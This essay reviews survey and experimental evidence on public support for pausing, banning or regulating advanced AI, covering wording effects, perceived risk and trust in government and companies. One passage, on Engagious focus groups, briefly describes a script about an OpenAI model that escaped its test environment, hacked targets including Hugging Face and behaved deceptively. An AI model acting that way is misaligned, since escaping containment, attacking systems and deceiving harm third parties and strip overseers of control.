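The Sentience Institute's 2023 survey also asked two versions of the pause question. One described the open letter and its warning, and the other quoted critics who said that AI research could "create enormous social and economic benefits". Support was 69.1% with the first version and 65.9% with the second (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024, *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*). This is a weaker test than YouGov's because respondents answered both versions and may have tried to be consistent.

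Rethink Priorities found a larger difference when it changed YouGov's question in April 2023. It told respondents that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, without giving the number, and added the view of other technology leaders who disagreed. Support fell to 51%, with 25% opposed, 20% neutral and 4% who did not know.

The fairer wording may not explain the whole drop, although Rethink Priorities tentatively credits it, because two other things changed. First, a fifth of the respondents chose a neutral answer. Among those who took a side, 67% supported the pause, compared with 74% in YouGov's two-sided version, so the neutral option may account for part of the gap. Second, Rethink Priorities recruited its 2,444 respondents through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and then adjusted the results statistically to match the population. *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes*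 compares a 2024 Prolific sample with a nationally representative one and finds the Prolific users more educated, more liberal and more experienced with AI.

Survey results can differ widely even when the wording is similar. Rethink Priorities asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and 70% said yes. When Monmouth University asked a very similar question three months earlier, 55% said yes. That 15-point gap is larger than the effect of any argument in the YouGov experiment, so it is risky to attribute a difference between two separate polls to a few words.

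Arguments can change people's beliefs about the danger of AI. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, the research group AI Impacts asked members of the public how arguments that AI is risky had changed their views. Adding counterarguments moved opinion in the opposite direction. If beliefs about risk drive support for a pause, a long campaign against those beliefs could reduce support more than a single opposing sentence in a survey does. The 2023 pause experiments cannot rule this out.

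#### Fathom's trade-offs

Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, designed a survey to find out what people would give up for safer AI. Its pollster interviewed 2,036 people online from January 29 to February 4, 2026, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds*. Respondents first rated 20 principles for a good future with AI, then rated some of them again with a trade-off attached, and finally chose between competing principles.

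Fathom's *AI Governance* reports that support "barely moved" when the questions mentioned a downside. With the downside included, 86% called it important to verify that AI systems meet standards "even if it slows innovation", and 87% said the same of holding companies accountable even if this exposes them to lawsuits.

This is weaker evidence of commitment than it seems. Respondents give up nothing by calling a principle important, and they can say it of as many principles as they like. The costs also fall mostly on others, and few respondents will worry about AI companies' legal bills. A fairer test would be whether respondents would accept a higher price for a service they use.

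Fathom's respondents were much more evenly divided on the either-or questions than in the ratings. In the ratings, 90% said it was important to verify that AI products for children are safe before children use them, but the public was split when the alternative was to release products faster and monitor them afterward. 83% supported slowing the development of artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-level abilities, until its risks are better understood, but respondents preferred international coordination on such AI to full American control by only 49% to 41%.

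Like guardrails offered as an alternative to a ban, monitoring gives children some protection with fewer drawbacks than a stricter rule, and many people who had endorsed the stricter rule choose monitoring instead. So even if a large majority still supports a policy when an "even if" clause states its drawbacks, that majority may disappear when the question offers a reasonable alternative.

Few experiments test the effect of drawbacks or rival goals more strictly. The conjoint experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) randomly varies whether a proposal aims at safety or innovation, but it concerns AI in workplaces, policing and warfare rather than limits on building advanced systems. None of the pause experiments described here presented people with a concrete drawback, such as a delayed medical treatment or a higher tax bill. The institute's pairings show large effects, but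 every voter appears to have answered every pairing. The institute mentions "split-sample experiments" in its methodology, but the published results list no separate groups for these questions.

### Do the pairings favor the sponsor's policy?

The institute itself prefers the policy that won its central comparison. The AI Policy Institute's *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation* says that Daniel Colson founded the organization to advocate oversight of AI and describes its core mission as showing that the public wants regulation. Tech Newsday's *US voters strongly prefer a cautious approach to AI* reported that, after an earlier poll, Colson said people wanted "a third path" between stopping AI and giving the industry free rein. Guardrails are that third path, and the survey offered only the two extremes as alternatives.

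The wording also favors the guardrails option. The ban has an obvious drawback, since it makes building something illegal, while the guardrails option lists only benefits and doesn't mention that the guardrails might fail. Yet in *The AI Safety Majority*, the institute calls keeping highly capable AI under human control "an unsolved problem" when it summarizes the case for regulation. Voters who had read that first might have trusted the guardrails less and the ban more.

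The institute's defense is that every option had to beat a rival, and that most of its policy questions paired each option with "its strongest objection". This is true in a limited sense. Each of the three central policies did face both of the others, and a sponsor that wanted only to make guardrails look good could have left out the ban or not reported its 63%. But the three central questions contain no arguments. Supporters' and critics' arguments appear mainly in the support-or-oppose questions, which include no rival policy.

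The institute also cites a 2023 check in which it paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions with identical wording and got similar results. This is reassuring about the panel of respondents, but it doesn't show whether the questions are fair, because both firms asked the same ones.

Better evidence comes from the Future of Life Institute, which favors a pause but also found more support for heavy regulation than for a pause or a permanent ban. Its questions differ too much from the AI Policy Institute's to compare exact figures. But two organizations with different goals both found that most people prefer strict rules to a ban, so the order of preferences is probably real. The size of the lead, 66% to 21%, is less certain because it depends on describing guardrails as if they work.

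The institute also did not explore the options between guardrails and a ban. Licensing might attract both people who want a ban and people who doubt that companies will follow standards. Voters easily preferred the approval board to no regulation in January 2025, which suggests that such a requirement does not deter many of them. No question in the June 2026 survey made voters choose between standards and a license, although that is a central difference between the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act.

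## How dangerous people think AI is

Some voters keep choosing the harshest rule on offer even when a milder one is available. One likely reason is that they think AI is more dangerous than other voters do. A simple inequality captures the reasoning. A person accepts a rule when

p × H × r > C

where p is the chance of a harm, H is how bad it would be, r is the share of the danger that the rule would remove, and C is what the rule would cost. Someone who sees a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe and thinks a pause would halve it should accept any pause that costs less than 5% of what the catastrophe would.

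People don't calculate this inequality when they answer a poll, but it still leads to predictions. Harsher measures have greater downsides, so people should need to see more danger before they accept them. People who find AI terrifying may still reject a rule they expect to fail.

Perceived risk combines how likely people think harm is (p) with how bad they think it would be (H), and their answers on the two can differ widely. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that around 60% of people in several polls were concerned about losing control of AI, but that most people consider an AI catastrophe unlikely. People can worry about an unlikely event because it would be terrible, so the same person could count as "high risk" in a survey about worry and "low risk" in one about probability.

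The evidence that worry and support go together is much better than the evidence that worry produces support.

### The seven-country experiment

In December 2025, the political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg ran the conjoint experiment reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country. The respondents came from online panels, with quotas for age, gender and education.

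Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI: three about the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare. A short text before each set described both benefits and dangers. The proposals varied at random in three ways:

- The purpose was to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI".
- Either government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules.
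- The rules would apply at either the national or the international level.

Respondents picked one proposal from each pair and rated both from 1 to 7. Across all countries, a proposal was 12.5 percentage points more likely to be picked if it aimed at safety instead of innovation. The other two features mattered about a quarter as much. In the table, a positive number means the first-named option made a proposal more popular, and parentheses mark results that are not statistically significant.

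| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over technology firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +22.2 | +5.2 | +3.4 |
| Germany | +21.0 | +5.7 | +4.2 |
| United States | +16.8 | +2.8 | (+0.4) |
| South Africa | +14.2 | (−3.0) | +7.0 |
| Brazil | +9.3 | −2.6 | +4.6 |
| India | (+3.0) | (+1.6) | +5.4 |
| China | (+1.3) | +10.5 | −4.0 |
| All seven | +12.5 | +2.9 | +2.9 |

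The 12.5 points understate how often people chose safety over innovation when the two were paired, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same purpose, so the purpose could not affect the choice. Without those pairs, the figures imply that people chose safety over innovation about 61% of the time overall and about 65% of the time in the United States.

This preference is clear, but many people seem to have held it weakly. Respondents chose the first proposal in a pair 55.8% of the time, 11.6 points more often than the second. A proposal's position on the screen therefore affected choices almost as much as its purpose did. Random assignment keeps this order effect from biasing the results, but the effect suggests that many respondents chose quickly or had no strong view. About 39% also failed a demanding attention check, and the preferences were slightly stronger among those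 who passed.

The preference for safety hardly varied by subject, at 12.1 points for the workplace, 11.8 for policing and 13.7 for warfare. It varied far more by country, and was close to zero in China and India. The Indian figure is imprecise because the weights made some respondents count up to 17 times as much as the average one. Without weights, the preference for safety is statistically significant in both countries.

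#### Perceived risk and the preference for safety

Before seeing any proposals, respondents placed AI on a scale from 1 ("always an opportunity") to 7 ("always a risk"). Lundgren and Tallberg preregistered a prediction that people who answered 5 to 7 would prefer safety more strongly than people who answered 1 to 3. The prediction was right. They describe the gap between safety and innovation as "substantially larger" among people who saw AI as a risk, though they show the difference in charts and not in a table.

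They found the same pattern for two related beliefs. People who thought AI's consequences were unpredictable preferred safety more strongly than people who thought them predictable. People who expected AI to affect them personally for the worse, whether at work, through policing or in war, also preferred safety more strongly than people who expected it to affect them for the better. This second comparison shows the influence of expecting harm rather than of merely being exposed to AI.

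People who correctly answered three factual questions about AI preferred safety about as much as everyone else. Social position mattered more than knowledge. The preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker among people with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job than among people with none of the three. If lawmakers and their advisers resemble the people with all three, they may underestimate how much voters care about safety.

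Chinese respondents were the most optimistic about AI and cared least about whether a rule aimed at safety, which fits the idea that perceived danger drives the preference for such rules. But Lundgren and Tallberg suggest another explanation, that people in China and India put more weight on economic growth. Seven countries are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

#### A weaker link with regulation in general

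The researchers also asked whether "AI requires regulation", again on a seven-point scale. People who saw AI as a risk scored 0.63 points higher than people who saw it as an opportunity, after adjusting for country, age, education, income, trust and several other traits. That is about as large as the difference between people over 65 and people under 35, or between people with high and low education. Political ideology and trust in government were not significantly associated with the answer.

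Support for regulation did not rise steadily with perceived risk, however. People who chose the midpoint, "neither an opportunity nor a risk", scored 0.21 points below those who saw AI as an opportunity. Some of them probably chose the middle of every scale. The simple correlation between perceived risk and support for regulation was only 0.11, which accounts for about 1% of the variation in support.

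China lowers that correlation because its respondents were the most optimistic about AI and also the most supportive of regulating it. People can want rules for a technology because they expect it to be important, without expecting it to be harmful, so a question about "regulation" is a poor test of whether fear is linked to support for restriction. The choice between safety and innovation is a better test because respondents have to say what the rules are for.

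#### What the experiment leaves open

None of the proposals mentioned a pause, a ban, a license or a penalty. "Strengthening people's safety" could mean a compulsory test or a total ban, so a respondent could choose the safer proposal all nine times and still oppose every measure harsher than testing. Some of the safety proposals were not coercive, because they let technology firms write the rules, which amounted to self-regulation.

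The choice between government and firms comes closest to a test of compulsion. In the United States, it made a difference of only 2.8 points, or roughly 52% to 48% in a direct contest. The preference for government-led over company-led standards was far larger in the AI Policy Institute's poll. One possible reason is that the institute asked only about that difference, while respondents in the conjoint experiment also saw the word "safety" and may have based most of their choices on it.

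Random assignment shows that aiming at safety causes people to choose a proposal more often. The researchers did not assign anyone's level of fear, so the experiment does not show that fear makes people care more about safety.

### Other reasons fear and support go together

People who are cautious about everything may rate AI as dangerous and support strict rules on it for the same reason that they would support strict rules on a new drug. *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance*, which surveyed 3,524 American adults and 425 technology workers about six uses of AI, names general risk aversion and skepticism about technology among the important drivers of attitudes to AI. If general caution explains much of the link between perceived danger and support for strict rules, a frightening news story could make AI seem more dangerous without changing what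 people want from the law.

Support for restrictions can also influence how dangerous people think AI is. A voter who already wants to rein in technology companies may call AI dangerous because doing so supports that position. People also take cues from policy itself. If a government proposes prison terms for building superintelligence, many will conclude that superintelligence must be dangerous.

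A more basic problem is that the questions overlap. In the seven-country experiment, the safety option mentioned "AI harms". Anyone who had just said that AI is a risk would find it natural to pick the proposal that protects against harms, so the two answers partly measure the same opinion.

Questions about slowing or stopping AI often have the same flaw:

- *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) includes a questionnaire that asks what "we should do about risks from advanced AI", with answers that range from acceleration to an indefinite pause. The item just before it asks how likely AI is to cause human extinction and how bad that would be.
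- The Future of Life Institute asked about a pause until AI is proven safe. Someone who doubts that AI is safe has nearly answered the question already.
- YouGov's 2023 question about the open letter gave people a reason for a pause before asking whether they supported one.

Lundgren and Tallberg used a scale that runs from opportunity to risk, which leaves no good answer for a person who thinks AI might cure cancer and might also kill everyone. Such people may have chosen the midpoint, and the comparison between high and low perceived risk excludes everyone who did. A better survey would ask separately about the likelihood of harm, its severity and the expected benefits. It would place the policy questions well away from these questions and word them without mentioning danger.

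Unlike the seven-country experiment, the regression in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* uses perceived risk to predict support for slowing AI and banning some advanced forms of it. The same doubts about common causes apply, because some other factor could lead people both to see AI as risky and to support these measures.

### Trying to change how dangerous AI seems

The most direct way to test whether fear increases support is to make people more afraid and then ask them about policy. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, did the first of these at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, who leads the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about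 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, after which the audience asked questions.

Attendees estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% before the event to 70% afterward.

That jump exaggerates the change. Attendees chose from seven ranges, and the median moved from the middle of one range (40–60%) to the middle of the next (60–80%). The mean rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people whose answers the researchers could match, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and 6 gave a lower one.

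The event mainly affected newcomers. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, for an average increase of 12 points. Among the 10 self-described experts, nobody raised their estimate and two lowered it. Most Americans know little about these arguments, so their estimates may be easier to change than those of a typical Harvard attendee. But the attendees chose to spend an evening listening to the arguments, so they may have been more receptive than most Americans would be.

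The audience was very unusual, with a starting median of 50%, ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. Only about half of the roughly 180 attendees appear in the matched results. The study also had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of answering twice or of wanting to agree with the speaker. Soares, the speaker, also co-wrote the study, although the surveys were anonymous.

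Kestin and Soares did not ask about any policy. The closest they came was asking whether people agreed with the statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Agreement rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement from 73% to 85%. In a 2023 national poll, 70% of voters agreed with the same statement. People can agree with it without supporting any particular law, so a researcher would still need to ask whether the 29 people who became more worried also became more willing to accept a pause.

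#### Randomized tests

In June 2024, Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke randomly assigned 1,985 Americans to four groups of nearly 500 for *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024). One group read about campaigns that use AI to deceive voters, for example with fake recordings. Two others read about AI for running campaigns or reaching voters, and a control group read nothing. The researchers then asked participants about a ban.

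All four groups then saw the statement that powerful AI systems "should be stopped immediately and forbidden for the time being". In the control group, 29% agreed, compared with 38% of those who had read about deception. This nine-point difference has a margin of random sampling error of about six points either way, so the true effect could be small or quite large. In other polls, roughly two-thirds of people support a pause. Agreement was far lower here, probably partly because the proposed ban would stop people from using powerful AI as well as companies from developing it.

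The researchers repeated the test later that month with 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents. Reading about deception again raised support for a ban. Democrats became significantly more supportive whether the candidates who had used AI deceptively were from their own party or the other one.

This is good evidence that a short message about harm can increase support for a very harsh measure, but weaker evidence about the effect of perceived risk. People who read about deception also reported less control over their own lives and saw a stronger violation of democratic norms, so they may have wanted a ban out of anger or a sense of powerlessness as much as fear. A faked recording of a candidate is also a much more familiar danger than human extinction.

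Messages about extinction have had smaller effects. Brewer and Wilson, with colleagues at the University of Delaware, randomly assigned Americans to see a hopeful message about social progress, a one-sentence "Pandora's box" warning that AI could spell the end of humanity, or neither. Support for developing AI was 58% with no message, 59% after the hopeful one and 55% after the warning. The researchers also varied the pictures beside the text, some of which showed menacing robots from films, but the pictures made no difference on their own.

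A single sentence is a weak test, and this test predates ChatGPT. Longer texts have larger effects. In May 2024, Americans who read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's dangers, including surveillance, errors and damage to education, became less supportive of developing AI by 0.67 points on a seven-point scale. Their belief that federal regulation is important rose by only 0.21 points. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article, which probably left the remaining readers more attentive than the control group and may have made the effects look larger.

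The difference between 0.67 and 0.21 matters to anyone who hopes to build support for a law by frightening people, because a reader can turn against a technology without concluding that the government should control it. In terms of the inequality, the article may have raised p and H without changing r, the reader's faith in regulation.

#### Which dangers people find persuasive

Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for organizations that campaign or advise on AI, also tested which warnings people find most compelling. They surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025, using 18 messages they had written, three each about jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four random messages and chose the most and least compelling.

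Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall, and worst or second worst in most groups. The researchers suggest this is because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to care about dangers unlike anything in their own lives. These explanations are plausible, but the test did not compare them.

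The ranking seems to clash with the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, which lists "replacement" and "extinction" as the top reasons people gave against developing advanced AI. But the questions differ. The institute asked people to rate reasons not to build a particular kind of system, and extinction is a very strong reason for anyone who accepts that it could happen. Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know what would move people to sign a petition or contact a representative, and losing a job is easier to imagine than extinction.

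Neither result shows how a message affects policy support. People are also poor judges of what persuades them, so the message they call most compelling may not be the one that changes their minds.

A recent incident may have made catastrophe easier to imagine. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups from July and August 2026, in which liberals and conservatives reacted to scripts about AI. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. In August, the firm replaced the warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment, hacked targets including the AI company Hugging Face, and behaved deceptively. Most participants had never heard of the incident. Many were horrified, and participants began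 to treat catastrophic risks as plausible.

The comparison is suggestive at best, because the firm didn't assign participants to the scripts at random, it changed other parts of the text between rounds, and focus groups are too small to measure public opinion. In July, however, participants supported all six policies that Engagious presented, including government testing, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Concerns about jobs, children and data centers may have been enough without fear of catastrophe. None of the six policies was a pause or a ban on advanced AI. Those measures would require much greater sacrifices, and support for them may depend more on believing that a catastrophe could happen.

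## Trust in government, companies and the technology

In the inequality p × H × r > C, trust in government should raise r, the share of the danger that a rule removes. Trust in AI companies should lower p, because people who think the developers are careful will expect less harm. So people who trust government should be more likely to support coercive measures, and people who trust AI companies should be less likely to. Surveys support the prediction about companies fairly well, but the results for government depend on which kind of trust a survey measures.

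### Three kinds of trust in one regression

The most detailed evidence comes from *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock et al., 2025), which analyzed the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults.

Their measure of support for slowing down averages the answers to three statements. These endorse public campaigns to slow AI, endorse regulation that slows it, and oppose such regulation, with the scores for the last one reversed. Their measure of support for bans averages three others:

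- a ban on developing artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans
- a global ban on developing sentience in robots or AI
- a global ban on data centers "large enough to train AI systems that are smarter than humans"

The data center ban would be a severe compute restriction because it would apply in every country. Respondents supported it about as much as the ban on smarter-than-human AI (averages of 4.64 and 4.66 on a scale from 1 to 7) and slightly less than the ban on sentience (4.82). But the regression covers only the average of the three bans, so it can't show whether trust matters more for data centers than for the other two. People may also support the ban on sentience for moral reasons unrelated to danger.

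The researchers measured trust in government, in AI companies and in the technology separately. Respondents said how much they trusted AI companies, whether they thought the creators of language models put safety over profits, and whether they thought an AI's creators can control all its current and future versions. They also said how much they trusted chatbots, large language models, robots and game-playing AI. The researchers measured perceived risk by averaging responses to four statements about human extinction and about harm to the respondent, to Americans and to future generations.

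Bullock and colleagues began with age, gender, income, education, race, political orientation and exposure to AI, which together accounted for only 8% of the variation in support for slowing down and 6% for bans. They then added the three kinds of trust, and finally perceived risk. The table shows the standardized coefficients before and after they added perceived risk. The coefficient in parentheses is not statistically significant.

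| Predictor | Slowing down, without risk | Slowing down, with risk | Bans, without risk | Bans, with risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | +0.23 | +0.16 | +0.20 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | (+0.05) |
| Trust in AI technology | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | not included | +0.49 | not included | +0.59 |
| Variation explained | 28% | 46% | 20% | 46% |

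Trust in the technology has the strongest negative link with support for both measures, while trust in government has a positive one.

#### What changes when perceived risk enters

Controlling for perceived risk shrinks every trust coefficient, and trust in companies no longer predicts support for bans. This happens because people who trust the companies and the technology also tend to see less danger. Perceived risk correlates at −0.39 with trust in companies and −0.43 with trust in the technology.

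Trust may reduce fear of AI, and less fear may reduce support for a ban. If so, the smaller coefficients understate how much trust matters, because holding fear constant removes the part of its effect that works through fear. Bullock and colleagues lean toward this explanation for trust in companies. But people may fear AI first and then come to distrust whoever builds it, in which case the larger coefficients overstate the influence of trust. Researchers cannot tell these possibilities apart by surveying people only once.

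Trust does little to improve predictions of who supports a ban once perceived risk is taken into account. Perceived risk correlates at 0.60 with support for slowing down and 0.64 with support for bans, so by itself it would account for 36% and 41% of the variation. Adding all the trust measures and personal characteristics raises both figures to 46%.

A tendency to agree with any statement may have inflated the 0.59 link between perceived risk and support for bans, because all four risk statements and all three ban statements are worded in the same direction. The slowdown measure includes one reversed statement, which offsets some of this tendency and may partly explain why perceived risk is more strongly linked to support for bans than to support for slowing down.

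### The puzzle of government trust

The positive coefficient on trust in government is surprising because the simple correlations are negative or close to zero. The government measure, an index of three questions, has a correlation of −0.05 with support for slowing down AI. Only one of the three questions asks how much people trust governments. Its correlation with support is −0.28, so people who say they trust governments tend to be less likely to want AI slowed down.

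Trust in companies explains most of the difference. People who trust governments tend to trust AI companies too, and people who trust AI companies tend to oppose slowing down. The simple correlation for government trust therefore picks up some of the opposition that goes with trusting companies. With two predictors, this formula separates them:

b₁ = (r₁ − r₂ × r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

Here b₁ is the standardized coefficient on government trust with company trust held constant. The correlations with support are r₁ for government trust and r₂ for company trust, and r₁₂ is the correlation between the two kinds of trust.

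For the three-question index, r₁ is −0.05, r₂ is −0.41 and r₁₂ is 0.50:

(−0.05 + 0.41 × 0.50) / (1 − 0.50²) = 0.155 / 0.75 ≈ +0.21

For the single question, r₁ is −0.28, r₂ is still −0.41 and r₁₂ is 0.68:

(−0.28 + 0.41 × 0.68) / (1 − 0.68²) = −0.001 / 0.54 ≈ 0

Among people who trust companies equally, those who score higher on the index tend to support slowing down more, but simply trusting governments more makes no difference.

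Extending the calculation to trust in AI technology gives +0.23 for the index, the same as the published coefficient, and +0.11 for the single question. Age, income and the other personal characteristics therefore barely affect this result.

Bullock and colleagues ran their own check, replacing the index with the single question in the full set of equations. The coefficient fell to 0.09 for both slowing down and bans, and to 0.08 for both once they added perceived risk. They correctly note that the direction stays the same and the results remain statistically significant, but the coefficient was less than half its original size even before they added perceived risk.

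#### Trusting governments and thinking they have power

The other two questions in the index explain what was lost. They ask whether governments have the power to regulate AI development and whether they can enforce such regulations effectively. A person can answer yes to both and still think that governments are dishonest or useless. On the seven-point scale, respondents gave governments an average of 3.09 for trust, but 4.84 and 4.79 for power.

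Without the trust question, the two power questions together have a correlation of about +0.07 with support for slowing down, and a coefficient of about +0.21 when company trust is held constant. These rough estimates, calculated from the published averages and correlations, suggest that the index's whole positive link with support comes from the belief that governments can regulate AI.

This fits the inequality well, since r depends on whether a rule would work, not on whether people like the regulator. However, the enforcement question asked respondents whether they agreed with a statement, so people who tend to agree with any statement may account for part of the link. The questions also referred to "governments" in general, so respondents might have had the EU or Chinese government in mind as well as the US government. Bullock and colleagues warn that the index may measure views about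 competence in enforcing AI rules better than it measures general trust in government.

### Why the seven-country survey found no effect

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* reports that when Lundgren and Tallberg asked whether AI "requires regulation", people with high trust in government scored only 0.12 points higher on a seven-point scale than people with low trust. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to +0.28, so the true difference could be zero.

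This study measured a different outcome from the American one. A person can agree that AI requires regulation while wanting only light rules, or even rules written by the industry. Bullock and colleagues asked about slowing development and banning some kinds of AI, and for those measures it matters more whether a government can make companies obey.

The studies also covered different countries. Lundgren and Tallberg's estimate combines the links within seven countries, and trust in government may not mean the same thing in China as in the United States. A positive link among Americans could disappear when averaged with weaker or negative links elsewhere.

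The measure of trust and the other variables in the equation probably matter most. Lundgren and Tallberg asked how much confidence people had in their national government, which is much closer to Bullock and colleagues' single question than to the index. They also controlled for trust in technology companies, but not for trust in AI technology. Under almost the same conditions, the formula above gives a coefficient of about zero for the single question. The two studies therefore agree more than their summaries suggest.

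Trust seemed to affect who people wanted to write the rules. In an exploratory comparison, Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with more confidence in their government had a stronger preference for government rules over company rules. People who trusted technology companies had a weaker preference, but even they slightly favored government rules. The preference was also 8.6 points stronger in the high-status group that cared less about safety, so the people who most preferred government rules were not the ones most worried about AI.

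### Whom Americans want in charge

Most Americans want someone to oversee advanced AI, but they disagree widely about who it should be. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 adults, conducted in March and April 2025 through the research organization RAND's American Life Panel. On a ten-point scale, 78% rated the importance of monitoring and overseeing the most capable AI systems at 6 or higher, and 48% rated it 10.

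Respondents then chose whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. They could pick the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight, or none of the above. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among those who chose another option, more than half wanted one of the two partnerships, while private firms and the US government each had moderate support.

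Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as the answer of people with no opinion. That is probably right for many of them, since the list had no "not sure" option. But a person who trusts none of the listed institutions would give the same answer. The earlier question about monitoring had also mentioned a nonprofit as a possible overseer, and the list did not include one. The largest group could therefore be a mix of undecided people, people who distrust every institution listed, and people who wanted a nonprofit. The mix matters because an undecided person might accept a new federal regulator that a distrustful person would oppose.

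The researchers also used a regression to compare people who chose each option with those who chose "none of the above". For each extra point people gave to the importance of monitoring, the odds of choosing a multinational partnership rose by 23% and the odds of choosing the US government by 12%, while the odds of choosing private firms fell by 9%. Over five points, the odds become 2.8, 1.7 and 0.6 times as high, respectively. Support for monitoring was thus more strongly associated with choosing an international body than with choosing the US government. People more concerned about Chinese leadership in AI were more likely to choose the US government or private firms.

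Men were more likely than women to choose private firms or either kind of partnership over "none of the above". In Bullock and colleagues' survey, women supported bans more than men did. Women's greater support for bans may come partly from less faith in any institution that might run advanced AI, but no survey here measured both in the same people.

The phrase "manage and operate" limits what the RAND results can show about coercive measures. Someone who wanted private companies to run AI systems under a strict federal law would have had to choose "private firms". Someone else might support an international laboratory that builds AI for everyone but reject an international agency with the power to punish American companies.

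A Fox News poll from December 2025 asked more directly about regulation. Pollsters asked 1,001 registered voters whom they trusted most to regulate the development and use of AI in the United States. As Fox News (2025) reports, the answers were:

- the tech industry: 28%
- state governments: 26%
- Congress: 24%
- the president: 11%
- AI should not be regulated: 11%

A clear majority, 61%, chose one of the three government options. But only 35% chose Congress or the president, and nearly all the coercive measures now before Congress would depend on federal officials. The question somewhat overstates this division, because voters who trust state governments most may also accept a federal regulator.

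In the same poll, 80% of voters preferred careful development to rapid progress. Since 39% chose the tech industry or no regulation, at least 19% of voters wanted careful development but did not trust any part of government most to regulate it. These voters may think of caution as responsible behavior by companies more than as a binding law.

*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that women and voters under 30 were more likely than men and voters over 65 to want careful development. Yet women and younger voters leaned toward letting the tech industry monitor its own creations, while men and older voters leaned toward Congress. A campaign that counts everyone who wants caution as a supporter of federal control would misjudge some of its most sympathetic voters.

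### Coercion by a government that people distrust

Most Americans doubt that their government will handle AI well. In a May 2026 CBS News poll, 47% of the adults asked said government policy would probably not ensure appropriate use of AI, 20% said it certainly would not, and only 6% said it certainly would (CBS News, 2026). In January, 63% of registered voters had little or no confidence that the federal government could regulate AI properly, about the same share as in 2023 (Fox News, 2026). Only 8% had a great deal of confidence, according to FiftyPlusOne's *Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home*.

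Many people who doubt that the government will get AI right must also support coercive measures. Verasight found that 67% of adults supported a pause, and CBS News found that 67% doubted the government would get AI policy right. If both figures describe the same public, at least 34% of adults hold both views. The surveys were nine months apart, so this minimum is rough, but the real overlap is probably larger.

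#### Hoping and expecting

One reason is that questions about a pause measure what people think should happen, while the CBS question measured what they think will happen. Someone who wants strict rules but expects lobbyists to block them would support a pause and answer "probably will not" to CBS. The high scores for government power in the 2023 survey support this explanation, since people can believe that a government could control AI without expecting it to.

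Democrats now have less confidence than Republicans in the government to regulate AI, but they are more likely to say it has done too little, which is rough evidence against the idea that distrust reduces demand for regulation. In 2024, 54% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, after Donald Trump had returned to office, the figures were 74% for Democrats and 61% for Republicans, according to Pew Research Center (2026). In a survey from February and March 2026, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026).

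This is good evidence that people can lose confidence in a regulator and still want regulation. It is weaker evidence that trust has no effect, because Democrats and Republicans differ in many other ways. Saying the government has done too little is also a complaint about the people in power, so the Pew and Annenberg questions may partly measure the same discontent. Someone who wants "more regulation" now may also be imagining a future administration enforcing it.

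#### Distrust of the companies

People may also want the government to step in because they see AI companies as a greater danger than the government. In the CBS poll, 78% thought the companies were trying to give themselves more power, and the same share thought they were trying to replace human workers. But 71% also thought they were trying to make scientific and medical advances.

Voters have become more suspicious of technology companies relative to government. In 2019, 58% saw big government as the greater threat to the country's future, and 35% saw big tech. More recently, 52% named big tech and 47% big government, according to Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*. This change may have made some people more willing to accept public control of AI.

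But a five-point lead is too narrow to explain majorities of two-thirds. And in Pew's February survey, people had less confidence in the government than in companies: 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The Pew and Fox results are compatible if people think the government is incompetent and the companies are dangerous. Someone with both views could reasonably prefer a weak regulator to none.

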